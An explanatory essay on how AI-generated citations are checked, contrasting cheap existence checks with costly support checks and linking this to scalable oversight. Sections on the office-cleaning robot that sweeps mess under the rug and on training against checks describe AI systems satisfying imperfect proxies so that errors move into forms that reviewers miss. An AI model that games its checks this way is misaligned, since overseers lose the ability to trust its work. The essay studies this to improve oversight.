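# Errors that pass cheap verification checks and what they imply for scalable oversight

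## Background: why some errors are cheap to find and others are not

AI systems write reports, code and research papers faster than people can read them, and the people who use this work rely on checks that take very different amounts of effort. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes moments, but finding out whether it supports the sentence that cites it requires someone to read and understand it. The lookup catches invented papers but misses real papers cited for claims they don't support, so the errors that remain after checking are not a random sample of the errors the system made. Citations are convenient for studying this because a person can check the same citation in several ways, from quick to thorough, and compare the results.

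### A working link to the wrong paper

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, describes one such error. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that their efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. It cited record 34407296 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, as evidence. The record is real, but it describes an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

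A link check sends the number to PubMed and tests whether a record comes back. One does, so the citation passes. A reader who followed the link could have seen from the title and abstract alone that something was wrong. A non-expert who checked a sample of citations this way for Jeong caught this one.

The model's figure was roughly right, and it named the right trial in its prose; only the identifier pointed to a different paper. Jeong does not say which trial it was. It was most likely the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, whose report, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), gives an efficacy of 91.3% over six months of follow-up. If the model had cited that report, a careful reader would have had to decide whether it supported the answer's exact wording. The abstract also records a gradual decline in efficacy, which doesn't fit well with the word "remained",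 and six months is a short time for an answer about the long term. Judging this takes some thought and some knowledge of how vaccine trials report their results, whereas a reader can notice in seconds that the cited paper is about eyes.

A *claim* is a statement that an output presents as true, and its *source* is the work the output cites for it. The *overseer* is whoever judges the output, whether a person, a team, or a person with help from other AI systems. A *fabrication* is a citation to a work that does not exist. A *misattribution* is a citation to a real work that does not support the claim. An *existence check*, such as the PubMed lookup, tests only whether the source is real. A *support check* tests whether the source backs the specific claim, which requires reading the source.

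Misattribution is much older than AI. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that was widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. They distinguish errors in a citation's bibliographic details from errors in how the citing text represents the source. They note that errors of the second kind are often harder to detect because the sentence is plausible and the reference is legitimate.

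A program can detect a fabricated citation by comparing its identifier with a list, without understanding the claim. A misattribution is harder to detect because the claim may be true and the source may be a good paper, but the source doesn't support the claim. Detecting that error requires comparing the two.

### Acceptance rates

A check's *acceptance rate* for a given kind of output is the share of those outputs that it accepts. If a set of citations contains 100 misattributions and the check accepts 90 of them, its acceptance rate for misattributions is 90%, and those 90 are *uncaught errors*. A check has a separate acceptance rate for correct outputs and for each kind of error, and a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show how these rates differ.

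An ideal existence check would accept every correct citation and reject every fabrication. It would also accept every misattribution, because a misattribution cites a real source. Better databases and more reliable lookups therefore help an overseer catch more fabrications, but not misattributions like the vaccine citation.

The same pattern occurs outside citations. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied the numbers in research papers that AI agents had written after running their own experiments. The obvious automatic test is whether a reported number appears anywhere in the agent's result files. This test catches a made-up number unless the same value happens to be in the files. But most of the unsupported numbers in the sample did appear in the files, where they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The test accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

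A check can avoid missing errors by accepting almost nothing, so the share of correct outputs it accepts also matters. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that looks at the text around a number and scores whether that text identifies the right result in the files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims that the checker certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and the annotators judged most of the rest traceable as well (57% in one sample, 72% in another). An overseer who treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore throw out more good numbers than bad ones. It is more sensible to send uncertified claims to a person, but that again requires human time.

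### What checking costs

*Verification cost* is the resources an overseer needs to find out whether an output is right. These include time, money and expertise, which are only partly interchangeable.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports how long it took people to check claims by hand. Three annotators each judged 1,952 short factual claims against web pages. For each claim, they read the question and the full response, went through up to ten candidate pages, and copied out the passage that settled the matter. The work took 294 person-hours, or about three minutes per judgement. At that rate, one reader would need ten hours to check a report with 200 claims. These annotators also had the candidate pages ready, and someone who must find the relevant passage in a long technical paper may well need longer.

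Scientific arguments take more work to check than isolated facts. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, divides the work of checking a paper into several tasks. The reader has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each and recover unstated assumptions. The reader must also judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations that a paper may mention in one paragraph and ignore in the next. Every new reader has to repeat this work, because prose does not record the structure of the argument in a form that one checker can pass to another.

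Ma also gives a reason why the problem has grown. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which acted as a rough filter because few people would put that much effort into something worthless. AI has made papers much easier to write without making them easier to check to the same degree. A community's filters work only while the total effort of checking all the papers stays within what the community can spare.

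AI can also reduce the time that checking takes. In a trial reported in *FactReview* (2026), graduate students with reviewing experience spent 95.6 minutes per paper and found 5.6 of the issues that the study counted. With an AI tool that extracts a paper's claims and gathers evidence on each, they spent 24.8 minutes and found 9.4, and the model calls cost $3.20 per paper. People still had to check the tool's output, since participants rejected about 15% of the judgements they examined on points that unaided reviewers had not raised. And if the number of papers grows more than about fourfold, the total time spent checking will still rise.

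Expertise is the component hardest to replace with money or time. Hackathon participants interviewed for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) described two limits on how well they checked AI output. When time was short, people who normally reviewed code in small pieces began to accept large ones with less scrutiny. In areas they did not fully understand, they could not reliably judge whether the output was correct, and a longer deadline would not have changed that. The non-expert who caught the ophthalmology paper ran into a similar limit. In less blatant cases, this reader accepted many citations that AI judges had rejected, and Jeong could not say who was right without bringing in specialists.

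More effort can even do harm. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023, told them that it was right most of the time but not always, and let them research the answers online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Hours spent are thus a poor measure of how much an overseer has learned, and the measure that matters is the effort needed to reach a correct verdict.

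### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to keep supervision accurate when an AI system's work is too long, too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) credits the term to Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who introduced it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a room that would still please somebody who spent a few hours examining it. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals track the real goal imperfectly, and a robot can satisfy them by sweeping the mess under the rug.

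Amodei and colleagues treated this mainly as a problem of limited time. The overseer can recognise a clean office but can only inspect it closely on occasion. They proposed combining occasional careful evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute, and having the system learn when the substitute is reliable.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. An overseer in this position might study an answer for a week and still not know whether it was right. Much of the later work, including debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, addresses this harder version of the problem.

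Citation checking mostly fits the scalable oversight problem as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described it in 2016, in which people can evaluate a system's work, but not often, because it takes too much effort. A reader with enough time and the right training can usually settle whether a paper supports a claim. This limits what citations can show about systems that exceed all human experts. It also makes citations useful for research, because an investigator can check a sample thoroughly and count the errors that a quick check missed, which is impossible where no thorough check exists.

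In both versions, the overseer has only partial checks. Some apply a quick test to everything, as a link checker does, while others apply a careful test to a sample. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that human oversight will remain too expensive for every action of a very capable system, in training or in use, and describes handing most of it to cheaper AI judges. These judges can cover far more cases, but they will be less accurate than the oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they judge. The paper predicts that a limited amount of careful oversight will prevent harm in the average case but not necessarily in rare ones, which a small sample can easily miss.

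### When the check becomes the training signal

Developers use checks to train models as well as to filter finished work, and training on a check influences which errors a model makes. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that highly rated outputs become more likely. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with a known answer. In both methods, outputs that the judge or check accepts become more likely. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly training, or selection among finished outputs, favours a high score.

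Training uses only the score. If a developer rewarded a model only for citations that resolve, the ophthalmology record and the vaccine trial would earn the same reward. Training would discourage fabrication but give the model no reason to prefer the right paper to the wrong one.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards what looks correct to human judges. They say that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is about incentives, and experiments are needed to test how far it holds in practice.

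An overseer who relies on partial checks therefore needs to know which errors pass the quick ones, whether training favours those errors over the kinds that checks catch, and where a limited amount of careful checking helps most. The answers depend on each other. If training moves errors into forms that the check accepts, the check will catch fewer errors whether or not the work has improved. An overseer who takes that drop as a sign of quality will cut back on careful reading when it is most needed.

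## How existence checks work and what they catch

An academic reference lists a work's authors, title, venue and year, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. An existence check searches a database of publications for a record that matches these details. Crossref holds the records that publishers file with their DOIs. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are broader indexes, and arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has its own catalogue. No database is complete, so many tools query several.

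### From reference to verdict

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe a fairly typical check, which they ran on 17,443 references that four language models had produced without a search engine. A program first splits each reference into fields. If there is a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref. It also searches Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the title and keeps up to five candidates from each. Every candidate then gets a score:

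s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the two titles, a is the overlap between the authors' surnames, and v is the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. The year term y is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a year off by one, and 0 otherwise. A reference counts as existing if its best candidate scores at least 0.85, and as fabricated if its best candidate scores below 0.60 or it has no candidate. Otherwise it is unresolved.

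The weights determine which errors get through. A reference may give a real paper's title, year and venue correctly but list the wrong authors. If no surname matches, the reference scores 0.80 and is unresolved. If half of the surnames match, it scores 0.90 and the program accepts it. Putting more weight on authors would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject more real references with misspelt names.

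Zhao, Tang and Qian compared 100 verdicts with human judgements. People agreed with 31 of the 32 "existing" verdicts and 29 of the 33 "fabricated" ones. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and people could not settle the other 15 either.

Some newer tools use a language model for the comparison. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches the databases one after another, then has a model compare the reference with the closest record so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. The team tested the tool on physics references, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. It sorted them into correct references, real papers with wrong details, and invented references with 88.9% accuracy.

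### Forms of fabrication

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, an AI detection company, found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The citations came from 53 papers, each of which had passed review by three to five experts. About two thirds of the citations were complete inventions, and another 27% mixed real and false details. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of 2,526 references that covers 14 types of error, ranked by how much work a person needs to detect them. The table shows the main forms of error. The examples come from Ansari, except for the drifted title, which is one of the types in HALLMARK.

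| Form | Example | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work in a real venue | An article on "avatar-based interaction" by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal | Title search |
| Invented identifier | The DOI given for the same article | Resolving the identifier |
| Recombined authors | A real paper on reasoning tests, with two authors missing and one added | Comparing the full author list |
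| Drifted title | A title one or two words away from that of a real paper | Title comparison with a strict threshold |
| Borrowed identifier | An invented paper on few-shot learning with the preprint number of a different paper | Comparing the title with the record behind the identifier |
| Unfilled template | "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Reading the reference, with no lookup |

A check cannot stop once an identifier resolves, because the identifier may be borrowed from a different work. A reader who clicks the link sees a real paper and may look no further. Borrowed identifiers were the main fault in 4 of Ansari's 100 citations and a secondary fault in 29. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in citations with real titles. One model gave the exact title of a published study of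 cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

To catch this, the program has to fetch the record behind the identifier and compare its title with the one in the citation. Kim and colleagues tested a check that only resolves DOIs, and it caught 21.8% of the false references in their set. The program can't compare titles when a citation consists of a record number alone, like the one in the vaccine answer.

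Author lists need closer attention than other fields. Topaz and colleagues tested models and found that references to real papers with working identifiers had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but a correct author list only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the models usually got the first author right and invented the rest. A check that compares only the title, first author and year would accept most of these references.

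Whether a reference that lists invented coauthors for a real paper counts as a fabrication is debatable. Under a strict definition it doesn't, because the paper exists and the reference only misdescribes it. Conferences have not agreed on a definition, and the choice affects which checker ranks best. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on real but misdescribed works as false positives, a different checker came first.

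### Checking web links

Deep research agents, which search many sources over many steps and write a report with citations, often cite web pages. No database lists every page that has ever existed, so a link checker requests the cited page and looks at the server's response. If the server returns an error, the model may have invented the address, or the page may have been real and since disappeared, which is known as link rot.

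*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate stale links from hallucinated ones. It classes a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if there is no copy. Across ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier, 5–18% of links did not resolve and 3–13% were hallucinated.

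Dead links that have archived copies need a different repair from those that don't. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead, but roughly two thirds of those had archived copies, so the agent had probably retrieved real pages from an outdated index, and a fresher index would help. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results, so a fresher index would not help them.

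Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate them, because a real page that was never archived counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. Many publishers' sites also block automated requests. Rao and colleagues didn't count these responses as dead links, which seems right, since nearly all the blocked pages they sampled with a real browser belonged to working sites.

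Three models then answered 435 questions with access to a link checker. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed while using the tool, 1.8% were still classed as probably hallucinated, and the checker could not classify 10–20% of each model's links. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. The experiment also measured only whether links worked, so replacing a dead link with a live page on another subject would have counted as a success.

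Academic search tools can prevent most fabrications by design. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how these tools retrieve real papers, label each one, and use ordinary code to reject any citation whose label is not in the retrieved set. Tay ran 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven, all of them real works with faulty records. This small, informal test found no fabricated references, which is consistent with the tools' design.

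### How common fabrications are

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references, looking only for titles that do not exist. The references came from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, the preprint servers bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Searching Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were websites, reports or badly extracted titles, so the researchers used a language model to remove non-academic items and clean up the titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search removed some more.

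Some references had failed to match before language models were in wide use, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers took that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess over it as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers extended this to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references among many good ones, so an overseer could not find the problem by looking for obviously bad papers.

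The method gives a total without identifying which references are false, and it is accurate only to the extent that the ordinary error rate stayed constant. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, summarise a stricter audit in *The Lancet* with a much smaller count. It counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title appeared in no major database. It found 4,046 fabrications in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate about 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit could not count invented references without an identifier, which probably explains part of the gap. Both audits show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

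### Where the checks go wrong

An audit can also flag citations that aren't fabricated. In the first version of a study of 50 survey papers about language models, İlter reported that 17% of the citations could not be resolved. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, went back to the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 "phantom" citations was fabricated. The program had read the references from PDFs and often captured extra text after a DOI, which made a valid identifier fail. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained most of the real fabrications. The corrected count was 13 fabricated citations in 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of those nine.

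Gaps in databases cause false alarms even when the references are extracted perfectly. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each reference. The model caught 96.7% of the false references but also flagged 47.8% of the real ones, because it tended to label a reference fabricated when a single database lacked it. They recommend flagging a reference only if no database contains it or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

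Badalova and Mayr compared five publicly available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had manually judged 33 of these references to be fabricated or otherwise faulty. The table shows each tool's acceptance rates, calculated from the study's counts.

| Tool | Faulty references accepted | Sound references accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 6% | 52% |
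| Hallucinator | 12% | 61% |
| HalRef | 27% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 45% | 72% |

The tools that missed the fewest faulty references rejected about half of the sound ones. HalRef accepted sound references no more often than faulty ones, so its verdicts did not help tell the two apart on this set, perhaps because it is built for PDFs in one conference's format. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document, so the exact percentages matter less than the number of false alarms.

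False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of false references without looking anything up, and wrongly flagged 5.0% of real ones. Of the 1,000 references, it would flag about 10 fabrications and 49 real works, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. If the fabrication rate were 0.39%, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate for arXiv, more than 24 out of 25 flags would be wrong.

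Kim and colleagues got much better results by running their own rule-based checker first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model with search tools. The best version caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. They treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the test set. Even with this performance, if 2% of references were fabricated, the checker would raise nearly two false alarms for every fabrication. Each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author, so a person has to look at it before anyone acts.

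The databases may also become less reliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their pipeline accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it would miss an invented work that several papers had cited. One of Ansari's examples, an invented computer vision paper, had appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint.

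### What arXiv and conferences do

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Hallucinated references are the first example of such evidence, and CERN Courier (2026) also lists comments a model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

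Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed arXiv's moderation before the ban, although moderators were not systematically checking reference lists. When journals published bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

arXiv has since limited the number of papers as well. From 1 October 2026 each author may submit at most two a month, according to a *Nature* report relayed by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). Submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up, as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. The limit reduces the amount of checking to be done without making any single check better.

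Some conferences now check references directly. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, ran an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review, though its organisers reported a significant rate of false alarms. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 of them.

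These penalties suit fabricated citations because an editor can establish that a paper does not exist without judging what any paper says. People can often dispute whether a real paper supports a sentence, so a misattribution will seldom meet a standard of incontrovertible evidence.

### What an existence check never reads

Misattributions like the vaccine citation pass because an existence check uses neither the citing sentence nor the text of the cited work. If an author moved a reference from a sentence it supports to one it contradicts, every step of the check would give the same result.

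The developers of these tools acknowledge that they do not check whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. Khajavi and colleagues exclude that question from their task, and Kim and colleagues restrict theirs to bibliographic details. Zhao, Wang and colleagues say that real papers cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented titles, though their own audit could not count such miscitations.

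## Misattributions and what it costs to find them

Some misattributions take much more reading to find than others. A reader can tell from the title alone that a cited paper is on the wrong subject, but may need to read the whole paper and several others to see that an author quoted it unfairly. Medical researchers have studied such errors, which they call *quotation errors*, since the 1980s, as Baethge and Jergas (2025) describe in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*.

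### Seven checks in order of cost

The table lists seven checks an overseer can run on a citation, ordered roughly from least to most effort. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) use a similar but shorter sequence for web citations in *Cited but Not Verified*: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts in the sentence that cites it.

| Check | What must be read | Who can do it | Time or cost per citation |
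|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The reference alone | A program | Almost none |
| Existence | The reference and the database's response | A program | A fraction of a cent |
| Identity | The reference and the record's title, authors and year | A program, with a person for doubtful cases | From a fraction of a cent to several cents; minutes by hand |
| Topical relevance | The claim and the source's title and abstract | A non-specialist or a model | Seconds |
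| Support | The claim in its paragraph and the passage that bears on it, or the whole source if there is no such passage | A reader who understands the field's terms | 9–31 seconds with the passage marked; about 3 minutes with several web pages to search |
| Fair use in context | The whole source, the argument that cites it, and other work on the question | A specialist | Perhaps an hour or more |
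| Attribution faithfulness | The system's outputs before and after a change to its sources | Someone who can rerun the system | At least one extra run, usually several |

The costs of automatic checks and the times for checking support were measured. The times for checking relevance, fair use and identity by hand are rough estimates.

Kim and colleagues report that rule-based tools can check a reference for a fraction of a cent. A single call to a language model costs cents, and a model that runs its own searches costs two to five times as much as that. People take longer to do the same work. The annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set of real and invented references, searched scholarly databases, publishers' websites, Google Scholar and institutional repositories. They then compared the title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with what they found.

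Much of the time in the support check goes to finding the right passage. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) timed annotators as they checked claims in news summaries from three systems. They needed 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a passage and 14 seconds when it pointed to the exact words. With the third system, which built its sentences from short claims tied to exact quotations, they needed 9 seconds. That system's citations were also shorter, so Guan could not tell which feature saved the last five seconds.

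Each three-minute judgement in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* cost $2.50. The judgements covered only web pages, because PDFs of dozens of pages would have cost too much to annotate, so academic citations probably take longer to check.

*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) reports that an average article cites about 45 others, and Baethge and Jergas found that medical authors use each reference 1.56 times on average. Checking all 70 or so uses, at about three minutes each, would take about three and a half hours, more than twice as long as the unaided reviewers in the FactReview trial spent on a whole paper.

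These studies can be compared only approximately, because people read at different speeds and get faster with practice. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) adjusts for this by dividing each annotator's time by their time on a baseline task.

### Why bad citations take longest to check

A reader can stop after finding a passage that supports the claim, but has to go through the entire source to conclude that no such passage exists. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* read the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. For 29% of the claims, they could not decide from the pages. Average checking times therefore understate how long it takes to catch a misattribution, because they include many good citations that a reader can confirm quickly.

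Reading only the abstract is a common shortcut. *Fact or Fiction* (2020), which introduced a widely used set of scientific claims for testing fact-checkers, had annotators compare each claim with abstracts instead of full papers. Abstracts were quicker to annotate and contained the evidence in more than 60% of cases, and earlier attempts with full papers had led to low agreement between annotators. But in the remaining cases, someone who reads only the abstract can't tell whether the evidence is in the body of the paper or doesn't exist.

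Sometimes the checker cannot get the cited paper. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that downloads the works a manuscript cites and has a language model compare them with the manuscript's claims. A typical manuscript took 11 minutes, most of it spent on retrieval. The tool found full text for only 57.6% of 992 references, and the rate ranged from 86% in computer science to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing works had no free copy on the web.

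Downloading also brings back the identity problem, since only 93% of the downloaded files matched the cited work. If the tool doesn't detect the mismatch, it compares the claim with the wrong paper. For some paywalled works, the tool retrieved only the publicly visible first pages and then reported that the source did not support the claim.

Checkers also have to decide which words a citation is meant to cover. Sarol and colleagues gave their annotators the whole paragraph and had them mark the relevant text. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Two checkers with different rules may test different claims against the same source and disagree even if neither has misread it.

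### One claim through the checks

Passing one check is little evidence that a citation will pass the next. The vaccine answer from Jeong's benchmark cited an eye study for an efficacy figure, yet its PubMed number passes the format check, which rules out little more than typing errors and unfilled templates. The number also passes the existence check, because the eye study is real.

The citation fails the identity check only if somebody compares the record's title with the trial named in the model's prose. Otherwise the error goes unnoticed until the relevance check, when somebody compares the record's subject with the claim.

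Suppose the model had instead cited the six-month report of the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, which was probably the intended paper. The citation would pass the identity check, which shows that the answer points to the intended paper. It would also pass the relevance check, because the title shows that the paper is about this vaccine's safety and efficacy. Many other papers on the vaccine would pass the relevance check too, including some that give no efficacy figure.

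At the support check, a reader who compares only the figures will accept the citation, but one who also checks the verb "remained" will object because the report records a decline. The model could fix this by writing that efficacy averaged about 91% over six months.

The corrected sentence has support, but it may still mislead because the user asked about safety and the figure is about efficacy. Judging whether the answer uses the report fairly takes a specialist or a lot of reading, because the reader needs to know how long the trial followed people for side effects, what later studies found, and whether the rest of the answer makes these limits clear.

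If the answer passes this check as well, the model may still have remembered the figure from training and then looked for a paper that fitted, instead of taking the figure from the report. The finished answer would look the same in both cases.

### Kinds of misattribution

The table lists the main kinds of misattribution and the earliest check at which a careful reader could notice each. Most of the examples are invented.

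| Kind | Example | First visible at |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong paper | An eye study as the source for vaccine efficacy | Identity, if the answer names the work it means; otherwise topical relevance |
| Right topic, absent claim | A text on Berlin's night-life as the source for Berlin being Germany's capital | Support |
| Overstated strength | "The drug prevents relapse", from a study which found that it may | Support |
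| Changed population or scope | A trial in adults as evidence of an effect in children | Support |
| Reversed finding | "Efficacy held steady", from a report that it declined | Support |
| Genuine quotation out of context | A sentence that sets out a rival theory, quoted as the author's own view | Fair use |
| Review cited for a result it only reports | A review article as the source for a disease rate that another team measured | Fair use |
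| One-sided selection | Two trials that favoured a treatment, without the three that did not | Fair use, with reading beyond the cited works |

Studies classify these errors differently. Sarol and colleagues rank seven error labels by seriousness: contradicted by the source, not substantiated, irrelevant, oversimplified, misquoted numbers, indirect, and a citation style so unclear that nobody can tell what the source is meant to support. A citation with several errors gets only the most serious label, so milder errors are undercounted.

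The model judge that Jeong used could answer only yes, partial or no. "Partial" could cover a source that is tangential, concerns a different population or points in the opposite direction. The number of misattributions such a judge finds depends heavily on whether "partial" counts as a pass.

Medical studies usually separate major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source, from minor ones. Baethge and Jergas give an example of each from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues. In the major error, authors stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. In the minor one, authors wrote "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

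The major error was easier to find. Searching the sources for the name of the syndrome would have exposed it, whereas checking the patient count required finding the exact sentence and reading it closely. So a check that takes more work doesn't always find a more serious error. But a reversed finding is both serious and hard to catch, because the source contains all the expected words and differs from the claim only in its conclusion.

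People also disagree about some of these judgements. In the seven studies that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baethge and Jergas consider this good and say that checking a citation is often straightforward, though agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones.

### Errors that a single passage does not reveal

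The methods that make support checks fast can hide a quotation's context. In Guan's experiment, the claims that took annotators nine seconds came with an average of 22 tokens (words or parts of words) of source text. Someone who reads 22 tokens may not notice that the author rejects the idea in the next sentence. Guan's system copies a quotation from the source and has a program locate it, which guarantees that each citation leads to real text but, as Guan stresses, not that the text supports the claim. The system may misread the passage, add the wrong date or place when it rewrites a sentence to stand alone, or match the quotation to a different occurrence of the same words. An overseer could use short excerpts for the support check and open the full source for a sample of citations.

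Citing a review for somebody else's result is a more debatable error, because the claim may be accurate. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons why many researchers count it as an error: readers don't find the original evidence where the citation sends them, the reviewers get credit for other people's data, and reviews often misquote their sources. Sarol and colleagues label such citations as errors but group them with accurate ones when training their model, because the content is often right.

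Citations are more worth following up when they form a long chain. Mocan and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Greenberg traced an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. Repeated citation had made the claim seem authoritative. Each citation in such a chain can pass a support check, because the cited paper does make the claim. A reader discovers the problem only by following the citations back to where the evidence should be.

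One-sided selection is even harder to find, because every citation in the answer may be accurate and fair to its source. To detect what the answer leaves out, the overseer needs an independent search of the literature or an expert who already knows it. Studies of citation errors mostly start from the citations that a paper contains. None of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed reported on citations that authors should have given but didn't.

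### Support and faithfulness

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate the question of whether a source supports a statement from the question of whether the model used that source. They study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them. *Citation correctness* is their term for support. They call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* *faithful* if it meets three conditions:

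- *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*, meaning that the model relied on the document when it produced the statement.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, uses "citation unfaithfulness" for citing a real work that doesn't support the claim, which Wallat and colleagues would call an incorrect citation. Under their definition, a faithful citation must also be correct, so a citation is not faithful if the model relied on the document but misread it.

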